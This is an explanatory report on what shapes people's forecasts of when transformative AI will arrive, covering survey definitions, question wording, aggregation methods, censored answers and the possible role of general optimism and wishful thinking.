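# What shapes individuals' forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive

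## What a timeline forecast is and three things that may shape it

A timeline forecast is a person's estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. Most of the interest is in transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Informed people with the same public evidence give dates for it that are decades apart.

The gap appears even within a single profession. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers, some respondents estimated how many years it would take before there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers. The median was 20 years, but roughly 15% of respondents said 7 years or less (2030 or earlier) and roughly 15% said 50 years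 or more (2073 or later).

One proposal is that forecasts vary because forecasters differ in general optimism, knowledge of how earlier technologies developed, and familiarity with AI. Why forecasts differ is a separate question from which are right, although evidence about one is sometimes relevant to the other.

### What the milestones mean

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, traces the term "transformative AI" to Holden Karnofsky. In 2016 he defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later writers have often defined it in more measurable terms, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

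The definition is based on consequences, which makes it awkward to use in a survey. Respondents have to guess when the capability will exist, when firms and public bodies will use it, and when the economy will respond. Sarma and colleagues treat these as separate stages, so on their account a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

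Surveys therefore mostly ask about narrower milestones that stop at capability:

- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI):** unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labour (FAOL):** for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI):** roughly, a system that matches or beats people across a wide range of mental work. Definitions vary a lot.

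The first two come from the Expert Survey. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as also requiring economic deployment, but under the survey's wording, machines only need to be able to do the jobs. Some older work defines HLMI less strictly, as machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, so a date forecast under one definition doesn't apply to the other.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an unusually exact definition of AGI. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. This definition excludes all physical work, whereas HLMI includes it.

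A precise definition of AGI can be a poor proxy for transformative AI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the definition on the forecasting site Metaculus as both too strict and too loose. The definition requires progress in robotics, so it might not be met until long after AI has taken over remote office work. But it leaves out the ability to pursue long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a system might meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The date a respondent gives for meeting such a definition is therefore only indirect evidence of when they expect AI to transform society.

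### A forecast is a distribution

A complete timeline forecast gives a probability for every year. The median year, which is the figure that usually reaches the headlines, is the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance. Suppose three people give these chances that HLMI will have arrived:

| | by 2030 | by 2045 | by 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Ben | 25% | 50% | 70% |
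| Cleo | 20% | 45% | 50% |

Ana and Ben both have a median year of 2045, so they would appear to agree in a survey that recorded only medians. But Ben gives a 25% chance that HLMI arrives by 2030, and Ana gives it almost no chance. Cleo's median is 2065, twenty years after Ben's, but her probabilities for 2030 and 2045 differ from his by only five percentage points. Her curve is nearly flat around 50%, so a small difference in probability becomes a large difference in years. Anyone trying to explain why people's median years differ will therefore be explaining some gaps that come from small differences in probability.

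For a related reason, Adamczewski recommends against reporting only the median year and suggests giving at least two points on the curve, such as the years when it reaches 20% and 80%.

Some medians are also conditional. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 results gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's expert panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If one person held all these beliefs, her chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and her unconditional median year would fall between 2050 and 2065.

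### How much disagreement there is to explain

Adamczewski fitted a curve to each respondent's answers in the 2023 survey and combined the questions about tasks and occupations. Among the middle half of respondents, the resulting probabilities that full automation would be feasible by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. For FAOL alone, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 clustered near zero and near certainty.

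A wide pool of forecasts can come about in two ways, however. Every expert may be unsure, or each may be fairly sure of something different, and only the second is disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured both. The panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. On many questions each expert gave a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. Murphy and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to each set of answers, mixed the distributions into one pool, and split the variance of the pool by a standard identity:

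total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

If one expert centres a forecast on 10% and another on 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of their own variances is 100. Their means each lie 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance of the means is also 100. Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them then each account for half of the total variance. In the full panel, uncertainty within experts made up 49% of the variance and disagreement between them 51%. Among members of the public who answered the same questions, uncertainty within individuals made up only 37%.

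This result covers the questions from the first three survey waves, all in 2025, that took answers in percentiles. Examples include the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist, the best AI score on a hard mathematics benchmark, and the share of new drug sales that will come from drugs discovered by AI, each by a fixed year. None of the questions was about when AGI will arrive, so this is not a result about timelines, though people could easily mistake it for one. The split also varies by question. Uncertainty within experts made up 65% of the variance for work hours in 2025 and 41% for drug sales in 2030.

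The same calculation would work poorly for dates in any case. Dates, unlike percentages, have no upper limit, and a few respondents give very distant ones. In the HLMI answers with the median of 20 years, the mean is 1,310 years, so the variance would mostly reflect a handful of people. The panel's half-and-half figure does support a weaker claim, that experts really do disagree about AI's near future, as well as being unsure of it.

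Profession seems to explain little of the variation in forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists pair by pair, and 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) were significant at the 5% level, not much more than expected by chance. The subgroups are small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences. Differing definitions explain part of the spread in AGI dates, but Sarma and colleagues think they don't explain all of it, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. This is a judgment based on a review of other work, not a measurement, but it is still a reason to look at the forecasters themselves.

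### The three-factor hypothesis

*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, the research group behind the Expert Survey, models a person's view of timelines as the product of their knowledge of AI and "other somewhat independent factors", such as general optimism and an understanding of technological history. AI Impacts makes this modelling assumption almost in passing, in an argument about who becomes an expert. AI Impacts does not define or measure general optimism there, or test whether optimism affects anyone's forecast. The three-factor account is therefore a hypothesis, and it is incomplete because optimism and historical understanding are only examples of the other factors.

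The hypothesis is meaningful only if the factors are "somewhat independent", meaning that they vary separately to some degree and that, for example, some people who know a lot about AI are gloomy by temperament. If everyone who knew a lot about AI were also cheerful, a survey couldn't show whether knowledge or temperament had led them to forecast an early date.

A causal diagram of the hypothesis has a box for each factor, one for the forecast, and one for whether the person becomes an expert. The simplest arrows run directly from each factor to the forecast. For example, someone who knows that productivity gains from electrification came two to four decades after its first adoption may give a later date for transformation without changing their date for HLMI. Someone who works with AI systems every day has seen both what they can do and where they fail, and AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise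 could shift a forecast in either direction.

Other arrows connect the factors to one another. An optimistic person may be quicker to try new tools, in which case optimism affects the forecast partly through familiarity. A person who studies AI will probably hear about its "winters", periods when progress stalled and funding fell, and so learn some technological history along with technical knowledge.

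The last set of arrows leads to the box for becoming an expert, and one of them starts at the forecast. People who already expect fast progress in AI have more reason to make a career of it. Experts would then give earlier dates than other people even if their training had not changed their forecasts, which is why AI Impacts suspects that expert forecasts skew early. An early forecast can be a cause of expertise as well as an effect of it, and researchers cannot tell which came first from a survey that asks everybody once. In this argument, optimism about *progress in AI* draws people into the field. General optimism plays a part only if it makes people expect faster progress in AI, and AI Impacts gives no evidence that it does.

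The spread in forecasts can also be explained by what people believe about AI, without reference to their character. Sarma and colleagues list several such beliefs, including whether present methods will reach AGI with more computing power and data or the field needs a new approach, and how fast a capable system would spread through the economy. Someone who thinks present methods are enough will naturally give an earlier date. The two explanations are compatible, because temperament, history and familiarity might influence which of these beliefs a person holds. But if people form these beliefs by argument and evidence alone, the three factors explain little of the spread.

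### Three meanings of "optimistic"

The word "optimistic" causes confusion in this literature because writers use it for three attitudes that need not go together. *General optimism* is a lasting tendency to expect things to go well, whatever the subject. *Pace expectation* is how fast a person thinks technology will advance, whether or not they welcome it. *Outcome optimism* is the belief that advanced AI will turn out well, whenever it comes.

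AI Impacts names general optimism as a factor, then calls AGI researchers "more optimistic" because they forecast earlier dates, so the word there describes how fast they expect AI to progress. Murphy and colleagues also use the word this way, as when superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) predict a larger market share for AI-discovered drugs than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 results from the same panel, the word refers to outcomes: 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over twenty years to be positive. The superforecasters' figure was about twelve points higher than the experts', although the two groups' median years for AGI were only three years apart.

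People can expect transformative AI soon without looking forward to it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the 421 entrants in one forecasting exercise as having "short-ish timelines" and seeing a high risk of AI catastrophe. Many of them came through an AI newsletter and its social media outreach, so they are not a typical group. The description also covers the group as a whole, so it can't show that the more fearful entrants gave earlier dates.

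Members of the public can also expect bad outcomes sooner than good ones. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey in Sweden, the largest class of respondents (46.65%) was mostly optimistic about AI's outcomes. About 40% of the whole sample expected AI to cause mass unemployment and about 40% expected it to raise living standards, but those who expected unemployment tended to expect it sooner. The two groups may not contain the same people, so this is weak evidence against the idea that people expect what they hope for to happen early.

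Keeping the meanings apart also changes what the hypothesis predicts. If a cheerful temperament leads people to expect good events early and bad events late, it would make forecasts earlier among people who look forward to advanced AI and later among those who dread it. In a survey that included both groups, the two effects could cancel out, so the survey would find no link between temperament and timelines even though temperament had shifted nearly everyone's answer.

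## How the question is asked and how answers become dates

A published date such as 2047 depends on what forecasters believe, how the question was worded, and how many answers were combined into one year. Explaining why people's forecasts differ therefore requires separating their beliefs from the effects of wording and aggregation. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is useful for this because AI Impacts has asked nearly identical questions in four rounds (2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024) and randomly varied the wording within each.

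### The Expert Survey and its headline dates

AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its survey. These venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, until it added three more conferences and a journal in 2023. According to its methodology *FAQ* (2025), the team wrote individually to every author whose address it could find, about 20,000 people in 2023, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% took part. The wider pool probably didn't cause the change in forecasts that year, since Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that respondents from the two original conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample.

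AI Impacts shows each respondent a random subset of its questions, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of the sample. This lets the survey cover more topics and test several versions of a question on comparable groups. Because assignment is random, any difference in answers between versions beyond sampling error must come from the versions themselves.

For each round, AI Impacts combines the answers about a milestone into one curve and reports the year in which the curve reaches 50%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give these 50% dates for the first three rounds. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported the 50% dates from that round.

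| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059, later 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts first reported an HLMI date of 2059 for the 2022 round, but small changes to its code and data cleaning then moved the result to 2060, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The drop to 2047 is therefore 12 or 13 years, depending on which 2022 date a writer uses. The 2023 FAOL date similarly changes from 2116 to 2110 when Adamczewski applies the original method.

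The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, and most of the change since then came in a single year. Over all four rounds, the date moved 19 years earlier. Eight years also passed, so the expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. The latest figure is also older than its publication date suggests, since respondents answered before any of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

### How much the wording matters

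The survey has two ways of asking when a milestone will arrive. In the fixed-probabilities version, a respondent gives the number of years until the chance of arrival reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, the respondent gives the chance that the milestone will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for FAOL). Each respondent gets only one version throughout the survey.

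Someone with a settled probability curve in mind would give matching answers to both. The raw HLMI answers from 2023, which Adamczewski sets out, don't match:

| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
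| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

When people were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20. When they were asked for the probability within a fixed number of years, the median was only 30% at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40. Easier milestones show the same pattern. For machines being able to do the job of a retail salesperson, the median answer to the probability question was 50% by 2043, but about 85% of people who were asked to name a date for a 50% chance gave an earlier one.

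The fixed-years version gave later forecasts in 2016 and 2022 as well. Grace, Stewart and colleagues say they don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. One possible reason for the gap is that the fixed-probabilities version requires everyone to name a year by which the milestone has a 90% chance of arriving. This assumes it will almost certainly arrive eventually, whereas respondents given fixed years can answer 0% for all three.

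The choice of milestone matters even more. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so FAOL ought to arrive at about the same time as HLMI or earlier. In the four rounds its date was between 56 and 104 years later. Grace, Stewart and colleagues call this surprising and suggest several possible reasons:

- Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".
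- People who get the FAOL question first forecast four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name one they expect to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may push their dates back.
- Some people may take "occupations" to include physical work but "tasks" not to.
- Some may be estimating when employers will actually replace workers, although the question is only about feasibility.

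Nobody knows how much each of these contributes. In the same survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years, against 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The projection assumes constant progress and covers one area at a time, so it can't show which date is right, but it suggests that the FAOL question draws unusual answers.

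Wording may affect people without technical training even more. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Two versions of the question produced estimates nearly six orders of magnitude apart, and the version that included examples of low-probability events produced the much lower ones.

By comparison, differences between groups of researchers can look small. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, whereas asking about fixed years instead of fixed probabilities moved the date 17 years later, from 17 years away to 34. Comparing surveys can therefore mislead badly. If one team asks AI enthusiasts for an HLMI date and another asks the public for the chance of FAOL within 50 years, the enthusiasts' forecast could easily be decades earlier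 even if both groups held the same beliefs.

Wording doesn't explain all the variation, because the raw answers above vary widely even among people who answered the same question. The versions were also assigned at random, so cheerful people, or people who know a lot of history, are no more likely than others to get a particular version. Mixing the versions therefore shouldn't create a link between a personal trait and people's answers where none exists, though it makes the spread look wider and any real link harder to see.

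Adamczewski writes in a footnote that if answers depend this much on the question, a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. This view has some merit, because a respondent who has never thought about a date for HLMI may come up with one on the spot. Traits such as optimism could then affect the answer without having shaped any earlier belief.

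### From thousands of answers to one year

Each respondent gives three points on a probability curve. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points using the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. It then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

The result can be quite different from the average of people's median years. Suppose Dina and Erik both think that HLMI is equally likely to arrive in any year in which it hasn't arrived already. Dina's median is 10 years away and Erik's is 60. For a forecaster with median *m*, the chance of arrival within *t* years is

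1 − 2^(−t/m)

Averaging Dina's curve with Erik's and setting the result to 50% gives

2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/60) = 1

which holds when *t* is about 22 years. By then Dina puts the chance at about 78% and Erik at about 22%. The average of their medians is 35 years.

The averaged curve reaches 50% so early because Dina is nearly certain that transformative AI will have arrived by then, which offsets Erik's doubt. If Erik moved his median from 60 years to 120, the average of the medians would rise from 35 years to 65, but the averaged curve would reach 50% only about 6 years later, at about 28 years instead of 22. A headline date calculated from the averaged curve therefore depends little on how late the late forecasters' dates are.

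The survey data show the same pattern. In the fixed-probabilities version, the averaged HLMI curve reached 50% after 17 years, but the median respondent said 20. In the fixed-years version, it reached 50% after 34 years, but the median respondent didn't give 50% until 40. Sarma and colleagues use a common shorthand when they call 2047 a median estimate, but it is the year when an averaged curve reaches 50%, which may differ from a typical researcher's answer.

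Averaging also produces a very long tail. Adamczewski calculates that the original method gives HLMI a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. For FAOL, the dates are 2051, 2110 and 2843. A minority who give FAOL almost no chance for centuries can hold the average below 80% until 2843, even if hardly anyone believes in that date. As with Cleo's median, the flatness of the curve also helps explain why the FAOL date can jump by 48 years between two rounds.

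Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to see which of these steps matter, and found that the method of averaging matters a great deal. One alternative is to take the median probability for each year, so that half of the respondents are above the group's curve and half below. This curve starts lower than the averaged one and later rises above it, which makes the group look more certain about the timing. Using the median and giving the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight, he got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

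He has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean. He chose the median because it gives the same result whether one combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability.

He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. If one pair of forecasters says 1% and 10%, and another says 0.1% and 10%, ordinary averaging gives about 5% for both pairs, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2% and 1.0%. But a single forecast of 0% makes the group's result zero, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%. He could cap the extremes, but the result would then depend heavily on the caps chosen. For these data, ordinary averaging gives roughly the same result as taking the geometric mean of the odds with every forecast below 10% raised to 10% and every forecast above 90% lowered to 90%.

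Combining HLMI with FAOL is more a decision about reporting than about statistics. AI Impacts had always published the two dates separately, which lets other writers choose which to cite. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the earlier HLMI date, and the other gave both. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that readers usually learn about the survey through its more dramatic result. If the two questions mean different things to respondents, though, his combined date of 2073 is a compromise between two forecasts rather than a forecast of any particular event.

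The choice of curve made almost no difference to the group's date, but it matters a lot for individuals. A gamma curve can pass through only two arbitrary points, and each respondent gives three. When the fit was bad, the procedure tended to match two points closely and ignore the third. Adamczewski estimates that the fit was extremely poor for more than 15% of responses. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. In the fixed-probabilities answers he examined, the neglected point was always the 10% or 90% point, never the 50% point. He avoided this problem by using more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Someone studying individual forecasters could therefore trust the fitted medians more than the fitted tails, or use the raw answers instead.

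### Answers that don't give a date

Some people answer a timeline question without giving a date, for example by saying "never" or "over 20 years." Statisticians call such answers censored because they only set a limit on the date.

The Expert Survey has censored answers too, although they look like ordinary numbers. Respondents given fixed years can enter 0% each time if they think FAOL will never happen, and at least 15% of respondents gave FAOL no chance within 50 years. From those answers, a researcher can infer only that they expect FAOL after 50 years, if at all. Respondents given fixed probabilities have to type a number of years, and some typed enormous ones. The mean answer for a 10% chance of FAOL was about 508,000 years, although the median was 40. Some of these numbers may be slips, but an enormous number is also an obvious way to write "never" in a box that takes only numbers.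 The gamma curve then distorts the answer further, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%.

Some respondents now say that the milestone has already arrived, which is a newer kind of censored answer. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online about AGI between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report on the poll, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five, and 3.9% thought it unachievable.

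The poll was small, and the 22.3% represents 23 people. Even if the respondents were a random sample of AI researchers, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. The result also can't show that expectations have jumped since the Expert Survey, because the poll's definition of AGI is much easier to meet than the survey's definition of HLMI.

A person who says that AGI is already here is judging existing systems. Two researchers might agree completely about what today's models can do and how fast they're improving, but disagree about whether to call them AGI because they read the definition differently. This should happen less often with stricter definitions. When Cybernews asked about superintelligence, meaning a system well beyond the best human experts in many fields, only 5.9% said that it already exists.

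Dropping censored answers from the analysis excludes the people at the two ends of the range. In the Cybernews poll, leaving out those who said "already" or "unachievable" would remove about 26% of the sample. If pessimists are especially likely to say "never", dropping them would also hide part of the effect of pessimism. Replacing "never" with a made-up figure such as 100 or 1,000 years is no better, since the size of any effect would then depend on the figure. Some statistical models can use the limits as they stand, but a better question avoids much of the problem.

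### What to compare between people

For a study of individual differences, the best single outcome measure is the probability each person gives to one milestone being reached by one fixed date, with the same wording for everybody. "Never" then becomes 0% and "already here" becomes 100%, so these respondents stay in the analysis, and researchers don't have to invent years for them or fit a curve. Someone who would have typed a million years counts no more than anyone else who says 0%. This measure also avoids exaggerating small differences, which is what made Ben's and Cleo's medians look so far apart.

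The milestone and date have to be ones on which people's forecasts differ. HLMI within 20 years works well, since the middle 70% of the 2023 answers ran from 4% to 75%. FAOL within 10 years would be nearly useless, because at least half of the respondents gave it 0%, which leaves little variation for personal traits to explain.

The fixed-years wording, which asks for the probability that transformative AI will arrive by given years, makes forecasts later. Comparisons between people still hold if it shifts everyone's forecast by about the same amount. But it might affect people who know a lot about AI less than people who are guessing, and the apparent effect of familiarity would then depend partly on the wording. Researchers can check for this by randomly assigning half the sample to each wording and seeing whether familiarity has a similar effect in both groups.

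Respondents also vary in how comfortable they are with probabilities. AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses the worry that people without much practice with them may say 5% when they mean something far smaller. If people who know AI well are also better with numbers, part of the apparent effect of familiarity with AI could be an effect of numeracy.

A single date also can't show how a forecast is spread over time, so asking only about 2045 wouldn't reveal the difference between Ana and Ben. Adding an earlier date would. A study that surveys the same people more than once should use calendar years. The Expert Survey counts forward from the day of each round, so "within 20 years" meant 2042 in the 2022 round and 2043 in the next, and respondents could have raised their answers slightly without changing their minds.

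Many existing surveys recorded only a year, but their data are still usable. Ranking respondents from earliest to latest forecast keeps very distant dates from dominating the analysis, and it puts "already here" at one end and "never" at the other. Taking the logarithm of the number of years is a common alternative, but it gives no value for either of those answers.

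## General optimism

People who usually expect things to go well might give early dates for transformative AI because they want it to come, underestimate how long projects take, or expect few obstacles. Optimism could also lead to a later forecast if the forecaster fears advanced AI and trusts that bad things won't happen soon.

### How optimism could change a date

Wishful thinking is the most familiar of these explanations. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) defines it as a causal effect in which wanting an outcome makes a person expect it more, or not wanting it makes them expect it less. Someone who hopes AI will cure a relative's disease would then give HLMI by 2045 a higher probability than the evidence alone would lead them to, while someone who fears for their job would give it a lower one.

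A forecast that turns out too early doesn't prove wishful thinking. Krizan and Windschitl point out that people can be too optimistic because they lack information or tend to choose high numbers on probability scales. They also set aside outcomes the forecaster can influence. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so she is right to expect a better chance of winning. AI researchers also have some influence over the outcome, since a field full of people who want HLMI may well reach it sooner.

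People can also underestimate how long a project will take even when they don't care much about the result. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, say that managers are often quite good at estimating the length of projects they aren't directly involved in. If that is right, this bias should affect people who build AI systems more than people who watch from outside. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", progress that comes from hard work and money, from "insight", progress that needs new ideas. Past projects are some guide to how long grind will take, but there is little evidence about how long insight will take, so temperament probably affects those estimates more.

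Expecting few obstacles to AI is a belief about the problem, and a person can hold it without being generally optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016), in a history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, describes several early researchers who expected few obstacles. Some thought that a program that could play great chess would have captured the core of human intellect, and others expected to work out how people think within a few years. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994. These forecasts were too early because the forecasters misjudged the problem, but that doesn't show whether they were generally optimistic. To find out whether general optimists expect fewer obstacles, researchers would have to measure both.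 The Forecasting Research Institute has already asked its expert panel which factors will enable or block AGI, so it could add questions that measure general optimism.

Wishful thinking would lead optimists who fear AI to give later dates than pessimists who fear it. If optimism instead makes projects look short or obstacles look small, optimists should give earlier dates whether they fear AI or welcome it. However, an optimist who fears AI might also give a later date because she expects governments to slow it down in time, which would not require wishful thinking about the technology. Researchers would still learn a lot by asking whether respondents welcome AI before looking for any effect of optimism.

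### Measuring general optimism

Psychologists usually measure general optimism with the revised Life Orientation Test (LOT-R). The University of Miami's *LOT-R (Life Orientation Test-Revised)*, a page by one of the test's developers, lists all ten statements. Respondents rate their agreement with each on a five-point scale. Three statements are optimistic, such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best", and three are pessimistic, such as "If something can go wrong for me, it will". The other four, including "I enjoy my friends a lot", are fillers and aren't scored.

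Each of the six scored answers is worth 0 to 4 points, for a total of 0 to 24. The scorer reverses the points for pessimistic statements, so a higher total means more optimism. Someone who agrees a little with every optimistic statement and disagrees a little with every pessimistic one gets 18. The test has no cut-off above which a person counts as an optimist.

Researchers disagree about whether the test measures one trait or two, as *The Role of Optimism and Psychosocial Factors in Athletes Recovery* explains. Expecting good things may be a different trait from not expecting bad things. The University of Miami page advises anyone interested in this difference to add up the two sets of statements separately. That would be sensible for AI forecasts, because the first trait might affect when people expect AI's benefits, and the second when they expect its harms.

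The test's reliability is moderate. One measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people's answers to the different statements agree closely. *Loneliness and Optimism among Polish Nursing Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic* gives an alpha of 0.78 for the original version, but Hinz, Schulte and colleagues (2021) found values from 0.57 to 0.75 in eight samples of adults in Germany and Colombia. The Polish study also gives correlations between the scores of four groups of students who took the test twice: 0.68 after 4 months, 0.60 after 12, 0.56 after 24 and 0.79 after 28. People's scores are therefore fairly stable over a couple of years, as expected if optimism is a lasting trait, but they contain enough noise to make any link with AI forecasts look weaker than it is.

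Most of the scored statements are about the respondent's own life ("for me", "my future"). A person could score 24 and still think that technology advances slowly, or score 5 and expect HLMI by 2030. Because the LOT-R has no question about the pace of technology, it is a good way to test whether people's general optimism affects how fast they expect technology to advance.

A brief search found no study that relates scores on the LOT-R, or any other scale of general optimism, to the dates people give for AI. All the evidence on this factor is therefore indirect. It comes from experiments on wishful thinking about other subjects, surveys that measured people's expectations of AI but not their temperament, and tests of whether forecasters' dates for AI fall conveniently within their own lifetimes.

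### Does wanting something make it seem more likely?

People tend to expect the outcomes they want. Krizan and Windschitl cite a study of the 1932 US presidential election in which 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's predicted that their own candidate would win. But this doesn't show that the wish caused the prediction. What voters knew about a candidate could have affected both their preference and their prediction, or some voters may have come to support a candidate because they expected him to win. The same problem would arise if a survey found that people who welcome AI expect it sooner.

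Experiments avoid the problem by assigning, at random or by design, which outcome people will want. In a 1951 version, children drew from packs of cards after being told what proportion were picture cards. A picture card won a point in some packs and lost a point in others. When 10% of the cards had pictures, nearly half of the children said they expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose a point. The effect was much smaller among adults in a later version, where 61% expected to draw the marked card when it would win points and 48% when it would lose them.

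Krizan and Windschitl combined the results of such experiments and found that the effect depends on what people have to do:

| Setting | What people gave | Samples | People | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | A prediction of what would happen | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 |
| Games of chance | A judgment of how likely it was | 9 | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations |
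| More natural settings | A judgment of how likely it was | 5 | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations |

An odds ratio of 2.26 is substantial. If 50% of people predicted an outcome when they didn't want it, about 69% would predict it when they did. Yet in the same kind of game, wanting an outcome made no measurable difference to how likely people said it was. One explanation is that people have to choose one outcome when they make a prediction. When a card has a 50% chance of being red, "red" is as good a guess as "black", so people may as well guess what they hope for. The effect on predictions did tend to be largest when the true chance was close to 50%, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

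This matters for AI surveys, which ask both yes-or-no and probability questions. If people must say yes or no to whether AI will ever do every job, hope or fear could decide their answer when the evidence is unclear. If asked for a probability, they can say 50%. The probability question recommended earlier for comparing individuals should therefore also be less open to wishful thinking.

The more natural settings are the closest to AI forecasting, and the effect found in them is small. If half of a group welcomed transformative AI, half didn't, and their average forecasts differed by 0.20 standard deviations, that difference would account for only about 1% of the variance in the group's forecasts. But the five samples gave quite different results, so 0.20 may not be a good guide to any particular case.

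The effect could also be bigger for AI. Krizan and Windschitl argue that people let their wishes influence their predictions less when they know somebody will check the answer, because they don't want to be badly wrong or disappointed. It will be decades before anybody can check a forecast for 2060. They also describe the psychologist Ziva Kunda's proposal that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can reasonably justify it. People can find plenty of evidence on AI progress to justify either an early date or a late one.

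Knowing more about AI might not remove the bias. Massey (2011) suggests that experience helps people tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but also gives them more ways to justify the predictions they prefer. Massey also notes that the claim that desire drives optimism has become controversial after decades of research.

### Dates for good and bad outcomes in Sweden

If wishful thinking strongly affected AI timelines, people would tend to expect AI's benefits early and its harms late. Filip Fors Connolly, Mikael Hjerm and Sara Kalucza collected data suited to testing this in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, the Swedish survey mentioned earlier. They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, first online and then on paper, and 1,026 (25.4%) responded between 24 June and 21 October 2024.

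The survey covered six scenarios. People said whether AI would lead to each one, and those who said it would then chose one of six periods, from "less than 1 year" to "more than 20 years". The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Scenario | Expected it at some point | Of those, expected it within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% | 69% |
| Mass unemployment | 40.9% | 68% |
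| Much better living standards | 40.3% | 50% |
| Serious damage to democracy | 38.7% | 72% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 33.9% | 28% |
| AI doing all jobs as well as humans | 28.4% | 46% |

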